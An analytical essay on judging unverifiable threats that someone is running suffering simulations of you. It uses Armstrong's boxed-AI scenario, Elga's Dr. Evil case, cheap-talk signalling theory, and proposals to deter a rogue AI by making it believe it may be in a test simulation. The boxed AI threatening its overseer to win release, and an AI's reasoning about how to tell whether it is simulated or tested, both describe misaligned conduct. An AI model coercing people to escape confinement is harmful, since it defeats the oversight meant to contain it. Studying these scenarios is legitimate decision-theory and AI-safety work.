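# How far to believe an unverifiable claim that someone is running simulations of you

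## What the threat says and what has to be judged

A simulation threat is a form of blackmail. One party claims to be running conscious simulations of another and says it will make them suffer unless the other does what it demands. It adds that the simulated people have the same memories and experiences as the original, so the person hearing the threat may be one of them. Philosophers have used such stories since at least 2004 to study self-locating belief, which is belief about who or where one is in a world whose general facts one may already know. The stories also raise a simpler problem in signalling theory, the study of what messages reveal about their senders, because the threat takes almost no effort to make and the person who hears it cannot look inside the other party's machines.

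The threatener claims to be running simulations of the target and makes a demand. The target has to decide whether to yield, meaning to do what the threatener demands. A copy is a simulated person whose experience is, from the inside, indistinguishable from the target's. A threatener that really runs copies is a runner, and one that only claims to is a bluffer.

### The boxed AI and Dr. Evil

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, posted a well-known version of the threat online in 2010. An artificial intelligence is confined to a "box", a computer whose only link to the outside is a text terminal. Dave, who has been talking to it, can release it. Its arguments have failed, and he is about to leave when it makes a threat. If he does not let it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him. Each will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes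 ago and relive his experiences since then. If a copy then decides not to release the AI, the AI will torture it for a thousand subjective years. The AI asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

The second half of this speech changes the threat. Up to that point the copies are hostages, and Dave could answer that he does not care what happens to them. But if every copy lives through the same five minutes and reads the same text, they all think "I am the real Dave", so thinking it does not show that he is. The AI's use of the future tense does not help him much either, because a copy would read the same promise to create copies and would be wrong to conclude that none exist yet and that it therefore cannot be one.

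Armstrong left the AI's honesty open, then asked readers to consider a very different problem, in which Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. A popular retelling, Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation*, raises the number of simulated beings from several million to a trillion and adds endless euphoria for those who open the box. A bluffer could inflate the number just as easily as the writer did. The article also grants that it is difficult to judge whether an AI is lying without knowing its motives.

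Six years before Armstrong, the philosopher Adam Elga described a similar case in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is preparing to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force writes to him that it has just created a duplicate of him, "Dup", in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup's experiences match his at every moment, including reading this letter. If Dup does what amounts to surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Elga argues, using a rule now usually called the indifference principle, that Dr. Evil should think himself equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and concludes that he ought to surrender.

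In Elga's set-up, Dr. Evil knows that the Force "never issues false or misleading messages". The assumption is sensible for Elga's purpose, since he wants to isolate a question about self-locating belief from the question of honesty. But it means that his answer applies only to a target who already accepts that the copy exists.

Elga's indifference principle requires equal credence only between indistinguishable situations within one possible world. He rejects as absurd the stronger claim that any two indistinguishable situations deserve equal credence even in different worlds, because it would oblige everyone to think it as likely as not that they are a brain in a vat. A world in which the Force has built Dup and a world in which it has merely written a letter are two different worlds. The principle therefore determines how Dr. Evil should divide his credence within the first world, but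 not how much credence he should give that world, which the story settles by stipulation.

Elga's critics have mostly focused on other parts of his argument. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, attacks the indifference principle, partly through an example in which Dr. Evil tells a woman named Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and numbered them. Weatherson remarks in passing that Morgan can be sure she has some number "as long as she takes Evil at his word". Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find Elga's derivation of the principle circular, but they accept the principle as reasonable and agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, provided he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans. Both papers assume that the duplicator is telling the truth. Without that assumption, Dr. Evil has to judge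 whether Dup exists before he can ask whether he is Dup.

### Five claims in one

The threat gives the target a reason to yield only if several things are true together:

1. The threatener is able to make copies of the target.
2. It is running them now.
3. The copies are conscious and share the target's experience.
4. The threatener will punish them if the target refuses.
5. It will spare them if the target yields.

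To simulate someone, a threatener needs information about that person as well as hardware. Dave's AI has met him only through a text terminal, and it is reasonable to doubt that a typed conversation carries enough information to rebuild a person. Elga's story needs a footnote assuming that Dr. Evil is confident that duplication technology exists, but not technology for fabricating memories from scratch. One published estimate for the technology in general, in the philosopher Bradford Saad's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), gives a probability of about 60% that large simulations containing conscious minds (tens of thousands or more) will become feasible, if technological progress does not halt in the next century. The probability that one particular threatener can run such simulations now can hardly be higher, because Saad's figure covers anyone at any time in that period.

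A party that could run copies may still not be doing so. Saad puts about 60% on people intentionally running such simulations on a large scale if they become feasible, and he counts making threats among the uses that could end in catastrophe. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists blackmail among the reasons an AI might have for simulating creatures that matter morally, along with creating "indexical uncertainty", which is doubt about which person one is. A party with these motives for running copies would have the same motives for saying that it is running them.

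Whether a simulation can be conscious is an open question in the philosophy of mind. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), a paper about AI agents that may be inside simulations, ties the question to functionalism, roughly the view that what makes something a mind is how it works, not what it is made of. Saad considers it unclear whether any existing computer technology is the right sort to support consciousness. If no simulation can be conscious, then a target who is having experiences can conclude that it is not a simulation, and that there are no suffering hostages.

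The claims about punishment and sparing concern what the threatener will do later. The target's decision should depend only on the difference between how the threatener would treat those who yield and those who refuse. The target has no reason to yield if the threatener would torture the copies either way or would never torture anybody. The Force's letter states both the punishment and the promise to spare. In Dave's case, the promise to spare those who open the box depends on the single word "only".

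If a target gives each of the five claims a probability of 0.6, their product is about 0.08. With 0.5 for each it is about 0.03, and with 0.9 it is still only 0.59. *Superintelligence 12* quotes Steven Pinker reasoning in this way about another danger, an evil genius with an army of robots. Such a person would need malice, talent, loyal accomplices and a good deal of luck, and Pinker asks readers to keep in mind the "chain of probabilities" that would have to multiply out.

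The five claims are not independent, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Suppose a target gives 0.6 to the threatener being able to make copies and 0.3 to it running them now. Multiplying these gives 0.18, but the threatener can't run copies without being able to make them, so the probability of both is 0.3. Each claim's probability should instead be estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, and those probabilities can then be multiplied. Saad states his figures this way, giving 0.6 to feasibility and 0.6 to intentional use given feasibility, which makes 0.36 for both.

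Dependence between the claims can raise or lower the result. A threatener that has gone to the trouble of making a million copies probably means to use them, which raises the chance of punishment given that the simulations are running. One that is cruel enough to torture them may also be less likely to keep its promise to stop. Unless we know how the claims depend on one another, five probabilities of 0.6 imply only that the whole threat has a probability between 0 and 0.6. The product, 0.08, is one point in that range, and a sceptic could lower it further just by splitting the story into more claims. Splitting the threat up is a good way to find its weak points, but the product is a rough figure at best.

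### Credence, evidence and cheap words

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Elga's illustration is baseball: one can be unsure whether the Yankees or the Dodgers won the 1955 World Series and still lean towards the Yankees. (It was the Dodgers.) Bayes' rule governs how a credence should change when evidence comes in, and it is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is

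odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a company gets an email from someone who claims to have stolen its customer files. Experience suggests that one such email in ten is genuine, so the odds start at 1 to 9. The sender then quotes a customer's correct home address. If real thieves do this 80% of the time and pretenders 8%, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 9, a credence of 10/19, or about 0.53. If pretenders could produce the address as often as thieves, the ratio would be 1 and the company's credence should stay at 0.1, however alarming the email is.

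Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender gives up nothing to send, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. The AI's speech to Dave is very close to cheap talk. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that a liar could not perform, or would lose more by performing than a truthful sender would. A standard example from biology is the gazelle that leaps high into the air when it sees a predator. Only a fit gazelle can spare the effort, so the leap is evidence that it would be hard to catch. In terms of Bayes' rule, a costly signal has a likelihood ratio well above 1, while the ratio may be close to 1 for cheap talk from a party that gains by persuading, whether or not it is honest.

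The quantities in the target's problem are these, with values for one worked case:

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of possible threateners that are runners | 0.1 |
| b | chance that a non-runner makes the claim | varies |
| r | share of claims that are true | depends on p and b |
| q | share of claims that are bluffs | 1 − r |
| N | number of copies claimed | 1,000,000 |
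| c | cost of running one copy | varies |
| G | threatener's gain if the target yields | 1,000 |
| m | cost of making the claim | near 0 |
| Y | target's loss from yielding | 100 |
| H | loss the target expects from refusing when the claim is true | 400 |
| k | cost of a check | varies |
| d | chance that a check exposes a bluff | varies |
| v | chance that the target checks | varies |
| L | bluffer's loss on exposure | varies |

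The target's gains and losses are in a different unit from the threatener's, so G and H cannot be compared. The five claims enter the table through p and H. Doubts about whether the threatener can make copies, is running them and has made them conscious affect p. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for these three claims, each assuming the earlier claims are true, would give the 0.1 used in the worked case. Doubts about punishment and sparing affect H, which is an expected loss and so already allows for the chance that the torture never happens, or happens even if the target complies.

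The target does best to start by asking what a party would gain by running a million copies and what it would gain by only claiming to, since that determines how common bluffers are. From this it can work out how far the bare claim should move its credence away from p. Next it has to consider N, which affects both the chance of being a copy and the credibility of the claim. A threatener can always name a larger number, and if the number is large enough, even a tiny credence seems to force the target to obey. Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging. The target can then look for evidence that a bluffer could not easily produce, and consider how the prospect of a check would change the number of parties that try bluffing. Finally, it can choose a response. One option is a refusal policy, a settled disposition never to yield to threats, however likely the target thinks they are to be true.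 A target that could hold to such a policy would not need an exact credence.

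## What a threatener gains by running the simulations and by only saying so

In Armstrong's story, only the Dave outside the box can let the AI out. Even if a million simulated copies of him press the release button, the AI stays in the box. The copies are useful to it only if they change what the original Dave does, and he reads the same words on the same screen whether or not they exist. Unless some trace of them reaches him, his decision depends on whether he believes the AI's claim, not on whether it is true.

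Running copies has a price, however. An AI confined to one machine would have to give up computing time that it could use to plan another way out. Suppose that taking one copy through the five minutes of the conversation costs c = 0.0002 in the threatener's units. A million copies then cost cN = 200. The threatener gains G = 1,000 if the target yields, and making the claim costs almost nothing, so the payoffs are:

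| | Target yields | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener runs the copies | G − cN = 800 | −cN = −200 |
| Threatener bluffs | G = 1,000 | 0 |

The bluffer is 200 better off in each column, whatever the target does, so in game theory terms bluffing dominates running. The threatener doesn't need to know how gullible the target is. If the chance of yielding is 0.3, for instance, bluffing is worth 300 on average and running is worth 100.

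Running the simulations benefits the threatener only if it raises the target's chance of yielding by more than cN/G. Here cN/G is 0.2, so the chance would have to rise from 0.3 to above 0.5. That might happen if the target can check the claim, or if it understands the threatener's design well enough to predict what the threatener will do.

A threatener can also exaggerate. It could run a thousand copies for 0.2 and claim a million, so that only the number in its message would be false. At this price, more than 5 million copies would cost more than the 1,000 at stake, so no threatener would run that many just to win it, even if the target were certain to yield.

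The argument for bluffing is weakest when copies take very few resources to run. If running a million of them lowers the threatener's payoff by only 0.001 in total, bluffing still dominates, but almost any other motive for running them would outweigh that difference. A civilisation with a galaxy's worth of hardware might be in that position, but it would seldom need anything the target could give it. A boxed AI needs a great deal and has very little computing power to spend on simulations.

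### Carrying out the punishment

A runner that meets with a refusal has spent 200 and won nothing, and it must now decide whether to torture the copies. Torturing them will not reverse the refusal, and it takes more computing. In Armstrong's version, a million copies living through five minutes add up to about nine and a half years of simulated life, while a thousand years of torture for each adds up to a billion years. If simulating the five minutes costs 200, simulating the torture costs about 21 billion, to avenge a loss of 1,000.

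A milder threatener might set aside 300 for the punishment, enough for seven and a half more minutes per copy. It would end up at −500 if it carried out the threat and −200 if it switched the copies off. If the target yields, the threatener has what it wanted and again has no reason to keep paying for the copies. A threatener that cares only about costs would therefore switch them off whether or not the target yields, and a copy would gain nothing by yielding to it. So even a threatener whose copies are real could be bluffing about the punishment.

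A kidnapper who plans to take more hostages may have a reason to harm the present one, because the next family will hear about it. But this builds a reputation only if others can find out what happened. If nobody can look inside the machine, the threatener can switch the copies off and announce that it has tortured them, a claim it can make whether or not it is true. Repeating the threat to the same target doesn't help much. The original Dave goes home unharmed after refusing, whatever happened to the copies. He can conclude that he probably wasn't a copy held by a torturer, but he still doesn't know how the threatener treats copies that refuse.

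The threatener might instead bind itself in advance. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes a strategy that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses from one that turns out best in the event. Conflict always wastes something in the event, but it does not follow that very clever agents would never risk it. Suppose that the threatener can rewrite its own program so that a refusal triggers the punishment automatically. Suppose also that the target can read the program, and that this raises the chance of yielding from 0.1 to 0.5. The threatener then averages

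0.5 × 800 − 0.5 × 500 = 150,

compared with 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for bluffing. Rewriting the program is the better choice beforehand, even though the threatener will regret it half the time. If the target can't read the program, the chance of yielding stays at 0.1, and the average falls to

0.1 × 800 − 0.9 × 500 = −370.

A commitment is worth making only if the target can see it, because a threatener can claim to have bound itself as easily as it can make the rest of the threat. The target also has some reason not to check for a commitment, since it would be better off if the threatener could not bind itself. The threatener could add that it has bound itself to punish anyone who refuses to check, but the target would have to check to verify that too. If the target is already known to have a refusal policy, the threatener might have no reason to bind itself at all.

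### Reasons to run copies anyway

In the worked case p = 0.1, so one possible threatener in ten really runs copies. Since the threat gives so little reason to run them, most threateners who do must have some other motive. The motive matters to the target because it affects what sort of simulation the threatener would run and whether the threatener would punish anybody in it.

One motive for running simulations is to find out how the target will respond. An AI able to simulate Dave in detail could try a thousand speeches, each on a different simulated Dave, and then give the real Dave the one that worked. Only one simulated Dave would have heard that speech, so only one would have been in the real Dave's position. The AI would have no reason to simulate a million more who hear it, and it would gain nothing by torturing any of the copies once it had its answer. A threatener with this motive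 may well have simulated the target, but it probably ran far fewer copies than it claims and didn't punish them.

Simulations of this kind need not be conscious. A rough predictive model may be enough to guess whether Dave will open the box. His friends could probably make a fair guess without a working replica of his brain. Comparing exact wordings would take a more detailed model. On a functionalist view, a sufficiently detailed model would be conscious, but nobody knows how much detail is enough. A target that has experiences can at least be sure that it is not one of the cruder models.

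A threatener might also enjoy torturing people. It would then need victims who are conscious, or who it believes are conscious, and the payoff table would no longer apply because the torture is part of the gain. But such a threatener has no reason to stop when the target yields. A spiteful threatener is worse for the target because it wants to hurt those who have crossed it and may leave others alone. It would punish refusal even at a loss, and it could save money by not running any copies until the target refuses.

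Some threateners may be unable to lie, as in Armstrong's second version of the story and in Elga's. An honest threatener must make conscious copies before it says that it has, and must intend to punish them, so it will make fewer threats than a bluffer. With 200 deducted from its payoff for the copies and another 300 for the punishment, it expects to come out ahead only if the chance of yielding is above 5/13, or about 0.38. A bluffer will make the threat at almost any chance above zero. Even if half of all possible threateners were honest, they might therefore make fewer than half of the threats people received.

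The remaining motives for running the simulations depend on someone checking. A threatener that has a record to protect, or that expects an inspection, has a reason to run whatever its audience can detect. If an inspector can measure only how hard the processors are working, any heavy calculation will do. If the inspector can read what the simulated people say, a good unconscious model is enough. The threatener would need conscious copies only if the inspector could distinguish them from unconscious ones.

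### Simulations to be run later

Armstrong's AI threatens to run its simulations in the future, and a threatener could postpone them much further. It could say that it will escape one day without the target's help, then use its new resources to simulate the target refusing and punish the copies. It would have used no computing power on simulations when it made the threat, so even a perfect inspection of the machine would find no copies, whether or not the threatener was sincere.

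The target can't conclude from this that it is safe, since it might itself be one of the later copies. But those copies will exist only if the AI escapes without the target's help, since the target has refused to release it. The AI would then have to spend resources on carrying out the threat when it could no longer gain anything from the person who refused. If the chance of escape is 0.2 and the chance that an escaped AI carries out the threat is 0.1, the probability of torture after a refusal is 0.02. A very powerful AI would need only a trivial share of its resources, which might raise the second figure. It would still need a motive such as spite, or an earlier commitment it could no longer undo.

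### Promises to simulate a rogue AI

Most of the published debate on simulations to be run later concerns the opposite case, in which people promise to run the simulations and an AI has to decide whether to believe them. Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007, on a mailing list and on a blog whose posts include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In his example, nobody yet knows whether 2040 will bring a friendly AI or a rogue one. The rogue AI would want only to calculate some number, C, to 400 decimal places, and would be about to turn the Earth into computer hardware to do so, killing everyone.

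Nelson would promise, loudly and publicly, that if the friendly AI came instead, he would ask it to simulate the rogue AI that might have been, with the same goals and observations, up to the moment when it decides whether to destroy mankind. If the simulated AI chose to destroy mankind, he would switch it off before it had calculated C. If it changed its mind and became friendly, he would let it finish the calculation by some harmless method. A real rogue AI that has read the internet will know about the promise, and it may be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated.

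Here the people are the threatener and the AI is the target. The punishment is cheap to carry out, since switching a program off saves resources instead of using them. It also takes very little to make the AI comply. In a more formal version among Nelson's 2007 posts, the AI gets a reward of 1 if it takes over the world without regard to the inhabitants, and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves them reasonable freedom. In a simulation, an AI that disregards them gets 0. If s is its credence that it is in the simulation, it does better to spare them when

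0.999 > 1 − s,

or when s is more than 0.001.

An AI could seriously doubt the promise and still reach that figure. Suppose it thinks friendly and rogue AI were equally likely, and that people with a friendly AI would keep the promise only 1% of the time, running one simulation each time they did. The chance of a friendly AI and a simulated rogue one is then 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, compared with 0.5 for a real rogue AI. The AI's credence that it is the simulated one should be 0.005/0.505, or about 0.01, ten times what it needs.

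Nelson wrote that neither he nor his reader would ever accept such an argument, and that the question was whether an AI might. He also guessed that if Elga were asked whether he would really let himself be deterred in Dr. Evil's place, his honest answer would be "No".

Alexey Turchin later took up Nelson's idea in *Message to Any Future AI*, which addresses the AI directly and argues that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans. Nelson had meanwhile described more specific problems in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). One was that nobody would bother to run the simulation, even if it took few resources. Another was a "credibility gap", in which people's promises have no effect on what they later do. They might not want to follow through, or might satisfy a vague promise in the most convenient way.

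The gap is the same problem that a boxed AI has with carrying out its threat. By the time anyone can run the simulation, the friendly AI has arrived and the danger is over. Running it will not make the people who promised it any safer, and no rogue AI will ever learn whether they kept their word. One of Nelson's own proposals looks especially exposed to the second kind of failure, because it leaves so much room to get out of the promise. In his "Open Promise" of 2007, people would promise to ask a future AI which promise would have been best for them to make, and then to keep that one, using no more than about 0.00001 of their resources.

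David Matolcsi revived the idea in 2024 in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He relies mainly on a reward. If humanity builds an AI that shares its aims, and then settles much of the universe, he wants some of humanity's descendants to simulate societies that are about to build AI. The simulators will watch any AI that takes over in one of these simulations. It must leave the humans alone, prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, and alter its own code so that it will never harm the humans. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, with a deduction for anyone it killed while taking over. One that fails gets at best a server to run on.

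Matolcsi's main example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in one of the simulations. With s again as its credence that it is simulated, it should spare the Earth if 10s > 1 − s, or when s is more than 1/11, about 0.09. Real AIs may lose more, because leaving people alive could delay their expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose them at most one part in a hundred million of the resources within reach, and says the simulators should offer significantly more than the AI expects to lose.

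He would prefer that the simulated humans not be conscious, or that willing actors from outside play them, so that nobody suffers in the takeover. But he cannot rule out conscious AIs, because if the simulators never created one, a conscious AI in the real world would know that it was not in a simulation, and the plan would fail. So he insists that even an AI that fails the test should end up satisfied with having existed.

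The main reason to believe such a promise is that it would be easy to keep. Matolcsi thinks that a small number of people who lived through the danger could supply the resources for the simulations from their own share of a very large universe, without everyone else's agreement. They would also have a motive apart from the promise, since many people would like to save the families of others who were less lucky. The AI does not have to be sure that they would keep the promise. One participant in the discussion below the post suggested that an AI with no idea whether they would do so would put the chance at 0.5 and still take the deal.

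Another participant denied that anyone today could make such a binding commitment, comparing it to a child's promise to spend all the money he ever earns on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. The critic answered that an extra hundred-millionth means little to a rich person today, who has a limited number of things to spend it on, but might matter much more to people who valued every additional planet as highly as the last. Matolcsi shares some of this worry. He described the commitment as his present self "yelling at my future self", and feared that if he promised only to think carefully about the matter later, he would decide, once safe, that the planets had better uses.

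In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for breaking it. The same would be true of people who had survived the arrival of AI and controlled a large part of the universe. Some of them might keep a promise out of honour or affection, which is more than Yudkowsky and Soares expect of an AI, but a rogue AI in 2040 would have to estimate how many would.

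Soares had already objected to proposals like Matolcsi's on other grounds, and the two argued at length in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. They disagreed partly about whether the simulations were necessary. Soares thought that running them added nothing to the argument, and that the only question was whether the survivors could offer the AI enough to make sparing people worthwhile. Matolcsi largely agreed for an AI that maximises its expected gains, which should be indifferent between a million simulations with a prize of ten planets each and a single one with a prize of ten million planets. He still wanted to run the million, in case the first AI to take over reasoned less abstractly and was moved by the number of simulations. They would use few resources compared with the planets, so here a party that means to keep its promise has a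 reason to run simulations as well as talk about them.

Soares also doubted that the survivors would have enough resources for the trade. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Under Matolcsi's plan, people in the branches where things went well would in effect give up resources on behalf of people in the branches where they did not. Soares calculated that if success required 75 lucky coin-flips in a row, there would be so few lucky branches that the survivors could hardly secure one star for the losers, even by giving up everything they had. Matolcsi replied that the flips need not start now. The lucky branches could include civilisations that split off from ours two hundred years ago, as long as they were similar enough to think of the same plan.

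Another participant objected that the AI could use the same strategy. An AI that had wiped out humanity could also simulate young AIs and reward those that ignored the humans. If it had won in most branches, it could run more simulations than the humans could. Matolcsi answered that the rewards would take far more resources than the simulations. Some people would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that valued every planet equally would have no reason to offer so much.

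Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. They mainly argue against a different scheme, which they have heard from AI researchers, of training an AI in a series of larger and larger simulations so that it could never be certain it had reached the real world. They reply that the AI could tell, because reality is large enough to include an explanation of how the AI came to exist and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If the AI made a brilliant trade on the stock market, it might see a billion trades made with human intelligence in response over the next day, which its operators would find very hard to fake.

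This is a good argument against engineers with present-day computers, but Matolcsi had already conceded that case. His simulators would have the resources of many galaxies and, if necessary, would set aside real planets where life could evolve and build its own AI. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a similar proposal from 2025, goes further, with simulators who remove the evidence of an outside world even from mathematics and logic.

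The other half of the 2025 reply is a more serious problem for Matolcsi. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a superintelligence might worry a little about powerful beings outside its universe, but say it has "no particular reason" to think those beings care how it treats humans. They say it could just as well worry about an alien who would be upset if it did *not* kill them. Matolcsi wrote his post partly to supply the missing reason, as evidence that people like us would want to run the simulations and reward kindness. The post is some evidence of that, but people who would forget their promise once they were safe have just as much reason to write such a post while they are afraid. An AI could also have worked out from the rest of the internet that humans would like to be spared. The promise should therefore add very little to the AI's credence that survivors would run the simulations, and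 it would have to judge that mainly from what it knew about people.

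## How far the claim alone should move the target

Cheap talk, meaning statements that are as easy to make when false as when true, is often worth believing. A stranger who tells you which platform your train leaves from has no reason to send you to the wrong one, but a stranger who offers you a "genuine Rolex" for fifty pounds would call it genuine whether or not it was. How far to believe such statements depends on how closely the speaker's interests match the listener's.

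### When cheap talk carries information

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains this with a job applicant, Sally, and a company, Rayco, which has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. Rayco thinks Sally is equally likely to have high or low ability, and only she knows which. Suppose she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high, and miserable in the demanding one if it is low. Rayco can then believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would put her in the job she would like less.

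Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and that Rayco can't easily monitor how well Sally does it. She wants that job whatever her ability, so she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a statement "self-signalling" when the speaker wants others to believe it if and only if it is true. Sally's claim was self-signalling in the original story but isn't here.

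Most advice falls between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case where the sender's and receiver's interests differ only somewhat. In the standard example, the sender knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to the number, and the sender wants the action to be slightly higher, say by 1/8. If the receiver took exact reports at face value, the sender would add 1/8 to the number. The receiver would learn to subtract 1/8, the sender would add more, and exact reports would stop meaning anything.

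A biased sender can still be honest if its reports are vague. Suppose the sender says only whether the number is below or above 1/4. The receiver's best guess is 1/8 on hearing "below" and 5/8 on hearing "above". A sender whose number is 1/4 would like the receiver to guess 3/8, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the reports. With a smaller number it prefers "below", and with a larger one "above", so it never gains by lying. As the sender's bias grows, the messages have to become coarser. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, a bias of 0.12 allows only two, and with a bias of 1/4 or more the sender can't convey anything.

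Every game of this kind also has an equilibrium that economists call babbling, in which the sender talks at random and the receiver ignores all messages. It is an equilibrium because neither side could gain by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction when Sally has every reason to be honest. They say people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" If Dave asks this about the AI in the box, the answer is "so that he will let it out", whether it is running a million copies of him or none.

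### Why no choice of words can help

The simulation threat is like the version of Sally's story in which she wants the better-paid job regardless. Suppose the threatener can send any message without using resources, and the target yields with some probability after each one. Running the copies takes the same resources whatever the runner says, so runners and bluffers both want the message most likely to work. If one wording made the target yield 30% of the time and another 20%, nobody would use the second. Every message in use must therefore be equally likely to make the target yield, and no choice of words can make the target yield to runners more often than to bluffers.

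A bluffer can also copy a runner's message exactly. A bluffer is then as likely as a runner to make the claim, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If every non-runner bluffs, the target's credence in the worked case stays at p = 0.1.

A ratio of 1 doesn't justify lowering one's credence either. Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, retells a story from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* that shows the danger of taking a message as evidence for its opposite. Cao Cao, a defeated general, can flee by the main road or the much worse Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires. Cao Cao knows the military maxim that a show of force hides weakness, so he takes the fires as a sign that the road is safe. A target makes the same mistake if it treats a threatener's obvious motive for lying as proof that there are no copies.

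However, a non-runner that expects a refusal gains nothing by bluffing, so it might not bother even if bluffing has no downside. Runners would then make up a larger share of those who make the claim than of those who could make it. Assuming that the claim has a small downside for whoever makes it shows how large this effect can be.

### A claim with a small cost

Refusing a false claim does the target no harm, so it should yield when rH is more than Y, where r is the share of claims that are true. With Y = 100 and H = 400, it should yield when r is more than Y/H = 0.25. Since p is only 0.1, the target would refuse if it learned nothing from the claim.

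Making a threat usually costs something, if only the time it takes to write and the goodwill of the person who reads it. Let m = 1 for runners and non-runners alike, and suppose that every runner makes the claim. If a non-runner makes it with probability b, then

r = p / (p + (1 − p)b).

It can't be stable for every non-runner to bluff. Then r would be 0.1, the target would always refuse, and each bluffer would waste 1. Nor can it be stable for none of them to bluff. Every claim would then be true, the target would always yield, and each silent non-runner would be passing up a profit of 999. The number of bluffers settles where the target is indifferent between yielding and refusing, with r = Y/H. Putting this into the formula and solving for b gives

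b = p(H − Y) / ((1 − p)Y) = (0.1 × 300) / (0.9 × 100) = 1/3.

Out of 1,000 possible threateners, 100 run simulations, and 300 of the other 900 bluff. The targets therefore receive 400 claims, of which 100 are true, so r = 0.25. If refusing a true threat leads to a loss of 400, the expected loss from refusing is 0.25 × 400 = 100, the same as from yielding.

The non-runners must also be indifferent between bluffing and staying silent, or they would all do one or the other. A bluffer loses m either way and gains G if the target yields, so the target must yield with probability m/G, or 1 in 1,000. If targets yielded more often than that, the other 600 non-runners would start bluffing, r would fall, and targets would stop yielding.

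The cost m doesn't appear in the formula for b, so if m falls from 1 to 0.01, a third of the non-runners still bluff, but targets yield only one time in 100,000. The rate of yielding keeps falling with m and reaches zero when m does. Non-runners then lose nothing by bluffing, so any proportion of them from a third upwards may bluff, which puts r between 0.1 and 0.25. The bare claim can therefore raise the target's credence, because some non-runners may have stayed silent, but never by enough to make yielding the better choice, because the silent non-runners would then start to bluff.

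Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, found a similar limit for Crawford and Sobel's game. As the penalty for misreporting becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. Kartik's penalty applies only to those who misreport, while m applies to everyone who makes the claim. If m applied only to bluffers, b and the rate of yielding would be the same, but runners would come out slightly ahead by speaking. Because m applies to runners too, they only break even and might stay silent. If half of the runners stayed silent, half as many non-runners would bluff, and a quarter of the claims would still be true.

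A more frightening threat is less likely to be true. If the target expects to lose 800 by refusing a true threat, it will yield at any r above 0.125. Then 700 of the 900 non-runners can bluff before the target starts refusing every claim, and at that point only one claim in eight is true. If the prize G doubles, b stays the same and the target yields half as often.

The results change if p is above Y/H. Suppose three in ten possible threateners are runners. Even if every non-runner bluffs, r is 0.3, and the target loses 120 on average by refusing. It does better to yield every time, although it has learned nothing from the claim about which kind of threatener it faces. It yields because of its prior beliefs about threateners, and seven in ten of those it yields to are bluffers.

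This may not last, since a sure profit of 999 for sending one message will attract people who had never considered making a threat. With 30 runners among 100 possible threateners, just 20 newcomers who run no simulations would lower p to 0.25, and any more would make refusal the better choice. Where few parties could make the threat, as with a single AI in a box, p can stay high.

The calculation assumes that targets work out their best response, but some will not. If one target in a hundred yields to anything, a bluffer earns 10 on average from a message that costs 1, so all the non-runners will bluff. For a more careful target, r is then 0.1, so the gullible targets who attract bluffers also make it safer for everyone else to refuse.

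### Bluffing in poker

Poker is the best-known game in which bluffing is part of good play. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), which compares two kinds of poker program, gives the usual reason. A player who bets only with strong hands is easy to exploit, because opponents learn to fold (give up the pot) whenever that player bets. Occasional bluffs leave them unsure whether a bet means a strong hand.

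Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player with a worthless hand bets another 100. If the opponent folds, the bluffer wins 100. If the opponent calls, which means matching the bet to see the cards, the bluffer loses 100. Bluffing therefore breaks even if the opponent folds half the time. Calling risks 100 to win 200, so it breaks even if a third of such bets are bluffs.

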